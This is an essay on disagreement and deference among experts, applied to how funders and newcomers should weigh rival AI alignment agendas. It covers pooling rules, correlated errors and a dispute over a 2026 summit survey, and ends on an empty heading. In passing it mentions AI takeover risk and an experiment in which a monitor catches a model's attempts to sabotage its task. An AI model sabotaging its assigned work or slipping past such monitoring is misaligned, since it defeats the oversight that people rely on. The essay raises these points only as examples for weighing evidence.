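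Cocchiaro and Trpin discuss a case from physics in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*. In 1975 a group led by P. B. Price claimed to have found a magnetic monopole (an isolated north or south pole), but Luis Alvarez and colleagues at Berkeley rejected the claim. Sociologists who studied the controversy argued that the data fitted both positions equally well.

Even so, Cocchiaro and Trpin think the physicists were under pressure to move toward each other's views. Following Christensen, they distinguish being reasonable from being accurate. Both groups might have been reasonable, but one was further from the truth, and a peer's disagreement is evidence that your own view might be the less accurate one. Evidence can also permit several credences while ruling out others, so the disagreement might be a sign that your credence is one of those it rules out.

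Permissivism, the view that the same evidence can support different credences, is most plausible when the gap between them is small. But hardly any funder would act differently at 0.70 than at 0.65. The gap between the sceptics and the concerned group was much larger, with final medians of 0.12% and 20%. If the same evidence permits both figures, it constrains the answer very weakly, and neither side should be very confident that its figure is close to the truth.

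### Why scientists hold on to their views

Scientists often keep their views when their peers disagree. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, disagreed publicly about how deadly the virus was and whether measures such as closing schools would greatly reduce deaths in the long run. Cocchiaro and Trpin, who use this as their main example, say the disagreement persisted even though the two men had more or less the same data.

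Many philosophers of science defend sticking with one's own theory, because a field whose members persist with different theories is less likely to agree too early on a false one. Joseph Priestley went on defending the phlogiston theory of combustion despite strong evidence against it, and some naturalists resisted Darwin's theory until they died. Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that such stubbornness often helped science in the long run, even if the individuals were irrational.

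This argument shows that a field can benefit when its members hold on to their views, but not that any particular member is likely to be right. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that scientists face two conflicting norms and that no formula settles which should win. Holding firm makes more sense when further evidence is likely, as when two teams are investigating the cause of a rare disease. If no more evidence is coming, as when two friends disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover, it makes more sense to conciliate. They also want scientists to consider the consequences of persisting when governments may act on what they say.

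By these standards, alignment researchers have good reason to keep pursuing rival agendas, since new evidence about current models keeps arriving. They have less reason to insist on their own estimates when advising a foundation, which has to decide this year and needs to know how likely an agenda is to work.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin avoids some of this conflict by shifting the debate from belief to acceptance. According to *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, she thinks people can't choose their beliefs any more than their height. But they can choose what to accept, meaning what they are willing to use as a premise in reasoning or a basis for action. She imagines Jack, a palaeontologist who stops accepting any claim his peers dispute. This leaves him few premises to work with, and if all his colleagues did the same, research in the field would suffer badly.

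Elgin thinks persistent disagreement is useful when both sides have enough expertise and the evidence is sparse or ambiguous, or when each side can solve important problems that the other can't. Each side then tests its position by developing it, and can regard the other as wrong without thinking it irrational. She doesn't want scientists to tolerate every opinion, but disputes between alignment agendas often meet her conditions.

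Researchers might not get the same benefits by exploring ideas they don't accept, because there is some evidence that dissent has to be sincere. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* cites experiments by Nemeth and colleagues in which groups with real dissenters performed better than groups where somebody played devil's advocate. Nemeth and colleagues speculated that people who had heard a devil's advocate felt they had considered the alternatives and became surer of their first opinion. But if Rosa lowered her credence to 0.4, she wouldn't be playing devil's advocate, because she could still sincerely think that interpretability was worth years of her work.

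Christensen anticipated this kind of defence and objected that investigators may do better science if they are irrationally confident in their pet theories, but that this doesn't make their confidence rational. The defender of Elgin replies that Christensen is assuming what he needs to prove. On credences, Christensen has the stronger argument. Even if the field would benefit from Rosa being 90% sure that interpretability will succeed, that benefit doesn't make success more likely. Elgin's proposal works better as an account of what Rosa may take for granted in her research than of what she should tell a funder.

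Researchers also can't easily foresee whether their persistence will help anyone. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis had his students wash their hands before delivering babies, against prevailing medical opinion, and a fall in deaths from childbed fever showed that he was right to persist. Requiring scientists to predict such a result before they persist would be too demanding. But his case is a poor guide to how often persistence succeeds, because people have forgotten most of the stubborn researchers who were wrong.

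### Who can use these arguments

Kelly's early view covers only people who have "thoroughly scrutinized" the evidence and arguments. He accepts that someone who has looked at them hastily should defer somewhat to someone who has studied them carefully. *Belief in the Face of Controversy* describes two ordinary reasons for dismissing disagreement: better evidence and better judgment. An adult, for example, needn't worry when a young child insists that five plus seven is thirteen. A newcomer who disagrees with experienced alignment researchers usually has neither advantage, and so can't dismiss their views on these grounds.

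The dispute between Kelly and the conciliationists hardly affects a trustee who can't assess the arguments herself. Suppose she knows only that one adviser gives an agenda a 20% chance of success and another, equally well informed, gives it 80%. Kelly agrees that 50% is at least as reasonable an estimate for her as any other. One adviser may have read the evidence correctly and be entitled to stay near his original estimate, but she doesn't know which one.

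After reading a few persuasive essays, a newcomer can be as convinced of his view as a researcher is after years of work. Good and bad reasoning can feel the same, so his conviction doesn't show that he has weighed the evidence well. He can check by stating the best objection to his view and then asking someone who holds the opposite view what he left out. If the answer surprises him, he hasn't yet done enough work to justify holding firm.

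Outsiders can still be right to hold firm on narrow points they have checked. If a newcomer reruns a published experiment and finds that the training data contained the test answers, he should stand by that finding until someone shows him what he has missed, even if senior researchers dismiss it. A trustee who used to run a technology company may know better than either of her advisers whether developers would adopt a safety method that made their products slower. But the newcomer's finding and the trustee's experience are little help in judging whether interpretability will work in time.

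## When an outsider should defer, and to whom

When a trustee's advisers contradict each other, she can't check their claims against her own answer, as a researcher in the dispute could. She has to decide whom to believe and how much. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem. His novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust those opinions enough to use them.

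Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Similarly, when two advisers disagree about an experiment, a trustee can ask which of them has run one like it. But nobody has seen a system far more capable than today's, so she can't use this kind of check on the main crux.

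Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many more truths about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. Being slightly less wrong than everyone else isn't enough. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it. Many alignment researchers are experts on very capable AI in the weaker sense, but it is unclear whether anyone is an expert in the stronger sense.

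### What it means to defer

Deference means adopting another person's credence in place of your own. Elga defines the complete form of it using a weather forecaster. If you defer to her completely and she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so do you, and the same goes for any other figure she might give. For a claim p and any number x between 0 and 1:

P(p | the expert's credence in p is x) = x

P stands for your own credence, and the vertical bar means "given that".

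Someone who defers like this trusts both the forecaster's information and her judgment, but sometimes you should trust only her judgment. For example, if you have secretly been seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%, you should believe what she would say if she knew. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a guru. Similarly, if a funder knows that another foundation is about to pay for the work her adviser recommends, and he doesn't, she should tell him and ask again.

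Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. Even if you usually trust a weather forecaster, you would conclude that she had gone mad if she predicted a shower of aubergines. To defer to her completely, you would also need to be certain that you had picked a good forecaster, and you can't be.

The alternative to complete deference is to treat an expert's opinion as one piece of evidence. Suppose a trustee thinks a project has a 30% chance of success, and her adviser recommends it and is 90% confident it will succeed. If she defers completely, she moves to 90%. But suppose she knows that he recommends 80% of the projects that later succeed and 40% of those that fail. He is then twice as likely to recommend a project that will succeed as one that will fail, so his recommendation doubles her odds from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%. If he recommends almost everything, say 95% of the successes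 and 90% of the failures, she should move only to 31%.

Complete deference also doesn't determine what she should believe when two experts give different figures, even if she would have deferred completely to either of them alone. The equation covers only what she should believe after hearing one expert, so she needs some way to compare the two.

### How a novice can compare experts

Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence a novice might use: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their expertise, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

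Alignment researchers do much of their arguing in public, where a trustee can watch. She often can't tell whether a premise is true, but she may notice that one researcher answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, since a practised debater can give those on any subject. Someone who has defended the same threat model for years will probably sound better than an engineer who spends her days training models.

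Some positions are also easier to defend in debate. A researcher who predicts what an unbuilt system will do can answer any experiment by saying that the future system will be different, while an experimenter has to commit herself to results that may go against her. Having an answer to everything is therefore more impressive when some of the answers could have turned out false. A trustee can reduce the advantage of fluency by giving both researchers a week to answer the same objection in writing.

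If an outsider defers to the majority, the result depends on whom she counts. Safety researchers in Field's survey took warnings of catastrophe far more seriously than academics and people in industry did. Goldman wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous. He also argues that people who merely copy a leader give the novice no further reason to believe that leader, though Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the principle behind this argument.

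Degrees, jobs and grants show what other people think of an expert. Goldman points out that the people who award them approve of candidates who have mastered their preferred methods and accept the basic claims they favour. A job at a leading AI laboratory is good evidence that someone can train and study large models, and that person may have seen unpublished results. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about whether anyone should build more powerful models. People who think nobody should build them seldom apply, so the opinions of laboratory staff leave out the views of many pessimists. Fellowships in AI safety instead select for people who were already worried.

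Interests are often easier to discover than competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have backed the more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, an outsider learns little from a favourable report if nearly all of that sponsor's reports are favourable, just as the trustee learned little from the adviser who recommended almost everything.

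Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should favour an expert who has no stake in the answer over one who does. In alignment, both experts usually have a stake. A laboratory employee may own shares that would lose value if the public thought the company's models unsafe. A researcher who has built her career on the risk of AI takeover would lose grants and standing if people stopped believing in that risk. Whole fields can also exaggerate their evidence to attract money, and a trustee won't discover this by asking more people in the same field.

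She can look for people who speak against their own interests. When Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, it admitted doubts about work it had promoted. Evan Hubinger works for Anthropic and still calls alignment a hard, unsolved problem. But he is also an alignment researcher, so the warning makes his own work look more important. People with a stake can still be right. Company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress, yet their forecasts beat the superforecasters' in Benjamin Todd's scoring.

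Goldman thinks a record of past success may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A novice can therefore confirm that an astronomer is an expert without becoming one. In alignment, people can so far build such a record only on current systems.

Luck can also look like skill when many people make predictions. If 200 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about six of them will get all five right. A trustee who hears of a forecaster only because the forecaster's bold predictions came true should ask how many other people made bold predictions and what else the forecaster predicted.

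### Following the consensus or picking a side

These signs may leave a trustee with several plausible experts and no clear favourite. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that she shouldn't try to pick one, and that on almost every question she should follow a weighted consensus of the people best placed to know. If they are her equals, her own view gets the same weight as each of theirs, which is called the equal weight view. If they are far more reliable, her view should count for almost nothing, just as she would ignore a sundial if she had an atomic clock.

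Lewis gives the example of Oliver, who knows nothing about trees and hears two people disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% sure that it is, and Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. Oliver's best estimate is 60%, and over thousands of such disputes he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards either of them. Like other conciliationists, Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also split the difference, but a trustee doesn't need to settle whether they should, because she starts in Oliver's position.

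Lewis would ask outsiders who think they have found a reason to distrust the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast badly doesn't justify preferring your own view unless you forecast better, and if ideology distorts their judgment, it may distort yours too. He also describes a student who learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. In a poll of 38 leading American economists, opinion was fairly evenly divided on that question, though all of them had presumably taken the introductory course. Similarly, a newcomer who thinks that one argument refutes interpretability should find out how its supporters respond to it.

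If an outsider has a new argument, Lewis suggests showing it to experts and seeing whether they change their minds. Two people who disagree about the argument's strength can bet on the result. They pay an expert to read it, and whoever wrongly predicted the expert's reaction covers the fee. A foundation could test an argument this way before basing a large grant on it.

The hardest part of following Lewis's advice is deciding who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew better. Most philosophers of religion believe in God although most philosophers don't, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose the subject. Similarly, safety researchers may worry more than other machine-learning researchers because they know more about the danger,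 or because worried people go into safety research.

Lewis suggests checking which group changes its mind when the two talk. Neither group changed its mind much in the organised debates about AI risk, so this check doesn't help here. He concedes that putting this much work into constructing a consensus starts to resemble forming your own view. If the experts are hopelessly split and nobody can tell which group is more reliable, he recommends having little confidence in any answer.

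Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this is too timid. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that whether it is reasonable to think you know better than an institution depends on whether anyone gains by correcting its mistakes. A $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake, because otherwise someone would have picked it up. Share prices are hard to beat for the same reason, since thousands of clever people can get rich by spotting an error.

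Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and outsiders who saw the mistake could neither correct it nor profit from it. The mistake could therefore persist, and he was willing to believe the economists who said the bank was wrong. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson agrees that contrarians can be right in such cases, because even insiders who know a critic is right may be unable to act on it.

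Yudkowsky didn't work out the monetary policy himself. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, he argues that picking the right side in a dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution. He compares it to predicting which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, rather than winning it. He thinks most people should expect to improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, and only after years of effort. But they can often pick a side if they can follow the arguments reasonably well and there are other strong signs of who is right.

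He also warns against lazy cynicism. Babies in American hospitals died of liver damage even though a better treatment existed. Some parents drove for hours every month to buy it in another state, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the babies died because their parents didn't really care. An outsider who accuses AI researchers of following the money should likewise ask what the researchers would be doing if the accusation were true, and then check whether they are doing it.

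The Bank of Japan is a weaker example than Yudkowsky thought. He wrote that its old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars, and that real output, which had been falling, grew by 2.3% once the bank changed course in 2013. Barnett (2023) checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* and found that output hadn't been falling, apart from during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend afterwards. Barnett doesn't say that creating more money was a mistake, so Yudkowsky may have picked the right economists and still greatly overestimated how much their advice would achieve. Funders are especially exposed to this error because they need to know how much good an agenda would do, as well as whether its supporters are right.

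Yudkowsky's most useful advice is to look at what experts gain by being right. AI companies earn money by releasing models, so if their staff all agreed that the models were safe enough, an outsider could reasonably give that consensus less weight than its size suggests. But an outsider who knows that an institution is unreliable still doesn't know which of its critics to believe. A trustee who can't follow the technical arguments also doesn't meet one of Yudkowsky's conditions for picking a side. She does better to follow Lewis and give some credence to each camp's view. A newcomer with technical training can follow some of the arguments and needs his own views to do research, so he has more use for Yudkowsky's advice.

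### Marking what you take on trust

Most people base their opinions partly on their own reasoning and partly on other people's, and easily lose track of which is which. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, borrows a remedy from Lean, a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean then treats the step as proved and checks the rest. Shlegeris suggests marking the unproved steps in practical arguments in the same way.

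He first accepted the case for AI safety research because of a short argument that AI far more capable than people would matter enormously and nobody knew how to give it a good goal. He later noticed that the argument relied on several hidden assumptions, including that no other technology would transform the world first and that researchers could do useful work before they knew how such AI would be built. He still thinks the conclusion was correct. But someone who doesn't know what their argument assumes may not notice when a good objection defeats it.

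A trustee considering a grant for interpretability might write down something like this:

| Step | Why she believes it | What should make her look again |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover is a serious risk | Two advisers who disagree about most things both say so | One of them changes his mind |
| Interpretability can reveal the aims of today's models | She trusts a researcher who repeated the main experiments | Another team gets a different result |
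| It will also work on far more capable models in time | Unresolved: her advisers say 75% and 40% | The method does much better or worse on the next, larger models |
| Developers will use it | She used to run a technology company | Developers skip cheaper safety checks |
| The team needs the money | The applicants told her | She learns of another grant |

Writing the list may show her that she has taken the applicants' word about their need for money, which she could check with a phone call. But she can't fill the gap at the third step by deferring to an adviser until she has a reason to trust one over the other.

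Shlegeris wants people to feel free to act on arguments they haven't fully checked, and equally free to say which parts they don't understand. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and suggested that their opinions generally improve the longer they are involved. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that on any question the whole movement gets wrong, longer involvement makes people's opinions worse, and nobody notices because everyone shares the mistake. Shlegeris replied that he had meant on average.

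Ngo's objection matters to funders who find most of their advisers through one movement. Lewis complained in 2017 that effective altruists praised independent thinking but in practice deferred to a few favoured "thought leaders". If a trustee fills every gap in her argument by deferring to someone from the same circle, all five steps may rest on one opinion. At least one of the people she trusts should be someone that circle didn't recommend.

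### When deference is warranted

An outsider has good reason to defer when the following conditions hold. These conditions apply to funders, newcomers, and researchers outside their own specialism. An interpretability researcher, for example, is a novice on how an army would respond to a coup.

- The experts are much more likely to be right than you are. Mizrahi argues that without this, an expert's judgment doesn't deserve to count as evidence. The best proof is a record of answers that novices could later check.
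- The question falls within their expertise. Lewis mentions astronomers who thought space travel infeasible. They knew how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but whether anyone could produce it was a question about rockets.
- You can identify the experts without first deciding who is right about the disputed question.
- They are telling you what they believe, and would have told you something different if the evidence had been different.

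If all four conditions hold and the experts agree, an outsider should adopt the experts' credence or one very close to it. If the experts disagree, her credence should usually lie between theirs. If the first condition fails, she has nobody to defer to and should stay uncertain.

Suppose a paper reports that a monitor catches 95% of a model's attempts to sabotage its task, and a funder wants to know whether the experiment was sound. All four conditions can hold here. People who run such experiments know how they go wrong, and they can inspect the code and run it again. The funder should pay a competent reviewer with no stake in the result to do this, or ideally a supporter of a rival agenda, who would be glad to find a mistake. If the reviewer finds none, the funder can defer to him almost completely. She should ask whether he repeated the experiment or only read the paper, and she shouldn't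 assume his verdict applies to far more capable models.

It is harder to decide whom to defer to on when very capable AI will arrive, because the conditions for deference are only partly met. AI experts have a better forecasting record than superforecasters, but nobody has a record of predicting this event, and the median dates given by the summit attendees and the expert panel were about 17 years apart. A funder shouldn't pick the group she finds more congenial. If one group gives a 50% chance by a certain year, another gives 20%, and she has no reason to prefer either, she can use 35%. She should first check that both groups mean the same thing by "very capable".

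The funder should also treat older forecasts as Elga treats the forecaster who doesn't know about the clouds. Someone who answered in the spring of 2026 didn't know how much mathematics AI would do by the autumn. She needs to know what he would say now, so she should ask him again if she can.

Whether an agenda is worth funding depends on several questions, and no one is an expert on all of them. The people who know most about the agenda often depend on it for their living, and nobody has shown that they can predict how it will fare with far more capable systems. The funder should therefore ask her advisers for a separate probability on each question, and defer only where the conditions for deference hold. Suppose she accepts a well-supported 80% chance that interpretability works on today's models. Her advisers give chances of 40% and 75% that it will then work on far more capable ones in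 time, and from her own experience she gives a 50% chance that developers would use it if it did. Multiplying these probabilities gives an overall chance of between 16% and 30%.

An adviser can't tell her whether that is good enough. The answer depends on how much her foundation would value success and what else it could do with the money, and she knows more about both than he does.

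## How to combine opinions that are not independent

Rosa tells a funder that interpretability has a 0.6 probability of working in time, and Henrik tells her 0.2. She has no reason to trust one more than the other, but she may still need a single number. Several rules can combine the estimates, and each assumes something different about where they came from. The assumption matters even more with twenty advisers, because people who have read the same essays can all be wrong for the same reason.

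### Averaging and multiplying

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.40. Another is the geometric mean of the odds. Rosa's 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1, and Henrik's 0.2 is odds of 0.25 to 1. Their product is 0.375, and its square root is about 0.61, which converts to a probability of about 0.38.

Few funders would care about the difference between 0.40 and 0.38, but the gap grows when one estimate is close to zero. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk were 0.12% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

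The arithmetic mean is right if you think one of the two estimates is correct and can't tell which. Suppose one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a billion. You should stay off the bridge, because the first engineer may well be right. But the geometric mean would put the chance of collapse at only about one in 32,000. The geometric mean makes more sense when both people are reading the same evidence imperfectly.

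Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, favour geometric averaging for people who have shared all their information. One reason is that the result is the same whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. Suppose an experiment doubles everyone's odds that interpretability will work, moving Rosa to 0.75 and Henrik to 0.33. The geometric rule gives 0.55 in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 0.54 if the funder averages after the experiment and 0.57 if she averages before. Dietrich and List defend the arithmetic mean only as a fair way to represent a group's members, but that restriction seems too strict given cases like the bridge.

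Arithmetic averaging also goes wrong if you do it one person at a time. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, describe someone with a credence of 0.3 who meets one person at 0.5 and another at 0.8. If she averages with each in turn, she ends at 0.60 or 0.53, depending on whom she meets first. A newcomer who does this gives half the weight to whoever he spoke to last, so he should instead list everyone's estimates and average them once.

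Both kinds of average always fall between the two estimates, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, imagine that polls have made you 70% confident that most voters favour a party, and you meet a rational person who is 80% confident. If she has seen your polls and some others, you should move to 80%. If she has seen entirely different polls, you should go above 80%, because together you have more evidence than either had alone.

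Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule for separate evidence. If two people have credences p and q, each should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose two people start at 0.5, examine different evidence and both arrive at 0.7. Each has evidence that raised the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, so multiplying their odds gives a combined 49:9, or about 0.84. The same rule would put Rosa and Henrik at 0.27, because his evidence against interpretability is stronger than hers for it.

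The formula assumes that everyone started at 0.5, but often they didn't. Easwaran and colleagues describe three friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If each gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, none of them has learned anything about that day, and the answer should stay at 80%. Multiplying their odds would count the climate three times and give 98%. The remedy is to divide out the shared starting odds so that they count only once.

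The starting point can change the answer a lot. Suppose Rosa and Henrik both started at 0.2 because most new methods fail. Rosa's evidence then raised her odds sixfold, which took her to 0.6, while Henrik found nothing that moved him from 0.2. Their combined credence should be 0.6. With a starting point of 0.5, the same two estimates gave 0.27. A funder who wants to multiply therefore needs to ask each adviser what they thought before looking at the evidence.

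Multiplying can also let a trustee defer consistently to two experts. Suppose she would adopt either expert's figure if she heard only that one. She can't consistently plan to split the difference when they disagree. Suppose 90% is the highest figure either could give. After hearing one expert say 90%, she would stay there if the other agreed and drop below it if he didn't. But if she defers to the first expert, her possible later credences must average 90%, so she has to be certain that the other will agree. The same argument then applies to each lower figure in turn, so she has to be certain that the experts will never disagree. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that she can avoid this by multiplying the experts' odds and dividing by the starting odds, provided that she and both experts started from the same credence and the experts' evidence is independent.

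People who share all their evidence can still check each other's reading of it, but their agreement adds no new evidence. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues adapt from Christensen, two meteorologists know that their data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% confident that the right figure is 60%, so each puts the chance of rain at 55%. When they learn that they agree, each becomes 90% confident that the right figure is 60% and raises the estimate to 58%. Agreement from a hundred more meteorologists with the same data could not raise it above 60%. Similarly, when alignment researchers who have read the same experiments make the same prediction about far more capable systems, a funder can be more confident about what the experiments support, but no more confident about the outcome than the experiments justify.

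| Rule | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.7 | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.70 | One estimate is right, but you can't tell which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.38 | 0.70 | Both people are reading the same evidence |
| Multiplying odds, from a start of 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.84 | Each person has separate evidence |

Most pairs of alignment researchers share some evidence and not the rest, so the right answer usually lies somewhere between averaging and multiplying.

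### How many opinions twenty people are worth

When you average the estimates of n equally reliable people whose errors are unrelated, the variance of the error falls to 1/n of one person's. If their errors have an average correlation of r, it falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The group is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses this formula, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish, to measure how much a panel of AI judges is worth.

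Twenty researchers whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Adding another thousand would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent researchers can never exceed one divided by the correlation, or 2 in this case. Clemen and Winkler derived similar limits for information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

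Nobody seems to have measured r for alignment researchers, so 0.5 is only an illustration. r is easier to measure for AI models, which can answer thousands of questions with known answers. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlation.

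*SynthAVE* (2026) reports that judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another version of a model already on the panel.

The same arithmetic applies to people as to language models. Suppose researchers' errors correlate at 0.5 within a school of thought and 0.1 between schools. Two people from different schools are then worth 1.8 independent opinions, nearly as much as twenty people from a single school, and four people from four schools are worth 3.1.

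Most people don't make this adjustment on their own. In the experiments in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007), decision-makers became more confident when their advisers agreed, but their confidence did not depend on how strongly the advisers' information was correlated. A trustee who hears the same answer from ten advisers will probably feel surer than she should.

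### Why alignment researchers err together

One reason alignment researchers' opinions are not independent is that they draw on many of the same essays and published experiments. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled why experts' judgments resemble one another and found that correlation between the cues they rely on plays a central part. If an influential experiment is misleading, it will mislead most of its readers in the same direction, however carefully each of them thinks.

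Sharing a funder also makes researchers' opinions less independent. If a foundation funds interpretability for five years, there will be more interpretability researchers to consult at the end, whether or not the agenda has gone well. If the foundation then counts their support as evidence for the agenda, it is partly counting its own earlier decision to fund it.

Deference causes double counting when people later report the borrowed opinion as their own. Easwaran and colleagues give an example in which one person has a credence of 0.8 and two others each have 0.6, all from separate evidence. Combining the three gives 0.9. But if the two at 0.6 talk first, each moves to 0.69. If the first person then treats these as independent opinions, she reaches 0.95, as if she had heard from four people at 0.6 instead of two.

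In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices so closely that their own choices no longer reveal their private evidence. Suppose newcomers choose between two agendas one after another, and each has a private hint that is right two times in three. A newcomer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows his own hint. If the first two choose debate, the third should choose it even if his hint favours interpretability, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after him should do the same. The group then has an 80% chance of being right, however large it grows. If twenty newcomers had written down their hints before seeing anyone's choice, a majority of the hints would have pointed to the right agenda 91% of the time.

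Selection biases the field's opinion even if its members think independently. Suppose 1,000 equally able people study AI risk, and only those who put it above 20% change careers to work on it. A survey of the field will find a median above 20% whatever the others concluded, and surveying more of its members won't correct this. People who expect very capable AI to arrive late also have less reason to start working on it now, so if the field's timelines are wrong, they are probably too short.

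### The dispute over the 2026 summit

The survey of summit attendees in February 2026 found strong support for doing more to prevent people from seizing power with AI. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to how the organisers produced this apparent consensus. In his account, they invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, centred on effective altruism and a few research offices. They gave attendees a reading list that included memos by high-status members of that cluster, several of which argued for more work on human takeover. Then they polled the attendees and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. Kulveit guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

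The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, and that some attendees had read the memos before answering the survey. But the organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI got more votes than some of the recommended ones. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, but did not have full data.

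Richard Ngo replied that this missed Kulveit's point. He listed five groups that worry about existential risk without belonging to the cluster: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's circle, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study social and multi-agent risks, and a group around Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. Ngo cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well on that test. He also objected to averaging the views of the field's few original thinkers with those of everybody else at a large gathering.

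The attendees' votes on the memos don't answer the charge of selection, because the organisers had selected the voters. The charge about the reading list is easier to test. If the organisers know when each person answered, they can compare answers from before the memos came out with later ones. Until somebody does this, a funder can treat the survey as good evidence of what one or two schools think. The answers of the 43 people who wanted more work on human takeover don't count as 43 separate reasons to fund it.

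### When a community's unusual beliefs deserve weight

If selection and deference explain everything a community believes, outsiders should give its opinion no more weight than anyone else's. But sometimes a community holds an unusual belief because its members have learned something. So it matters whether members joined because of the belief or came to it by learning, and people who have followed the community for years may know which happened when outsiders don't.

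Suppose half the population starts out sceptical of a claim, with a credence of 1/3, and the other half starts at 1/2. A researcher investigates. There is a 10% chance that her findings justify raising her credence by 1/6, a 10% chance that they justify lowering it by the same amount, and an 80% chance that she learns nothing. She then announces that her credence is 1/2.

An outsider can't tell whether she is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so he should raise his own credence by only a ninth of 1/6, or just under two percentage points. A friend who knows she used to be a sceptic should raise his by the full 1/6, or about 17 points, while a friend who knows she was always an enthusiast shouldn't change his at all. All three heard the same announcement, but they should respond differently because they know different things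 about her starting view. A funder also needs to know that starting view before multiplying Rosa's odds by Henrik's.

By this standard, it isn't enough for a community to say that its critics haven't studied the arguments. Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism better than most people do, but the rest of the world doesn't defer to them about it. Critics often know that a community has studied a question for longer and still aren't persuaded, which is some evidence that the community is wrong. Its members need a reason to think that they have learned more than the critics would expect.

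One objection is that a community might have had unusual instincts from the start and still have a good record. People in effective altruism, for example, have long taken possibilities from science fiction more seriously than most people do, and some of those possibilities have since come true. The reply is that outsiders can see this record too, so anyone who gives it more weight than they do needs a further reason. That reply is weaker when outsiders haven't looked. The better forecasts that AI experts made in the 2022 tournament are public, but many people who dismiss AI risk have probably never seen them.

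Among alignment researchers, doubts about ambitious reverse-engineering pass this test fairly well, since Neel Nanda's team promoted the work before coming to doubt it. Concern about AI takeover is harder to judge, because it was the reason many people joined the field. A funder could ask researchers what they believed before they joined and what changed their minds. She should also ask some people who left, since the evidence may have made them less worried.

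### Collecting opinions before combining them

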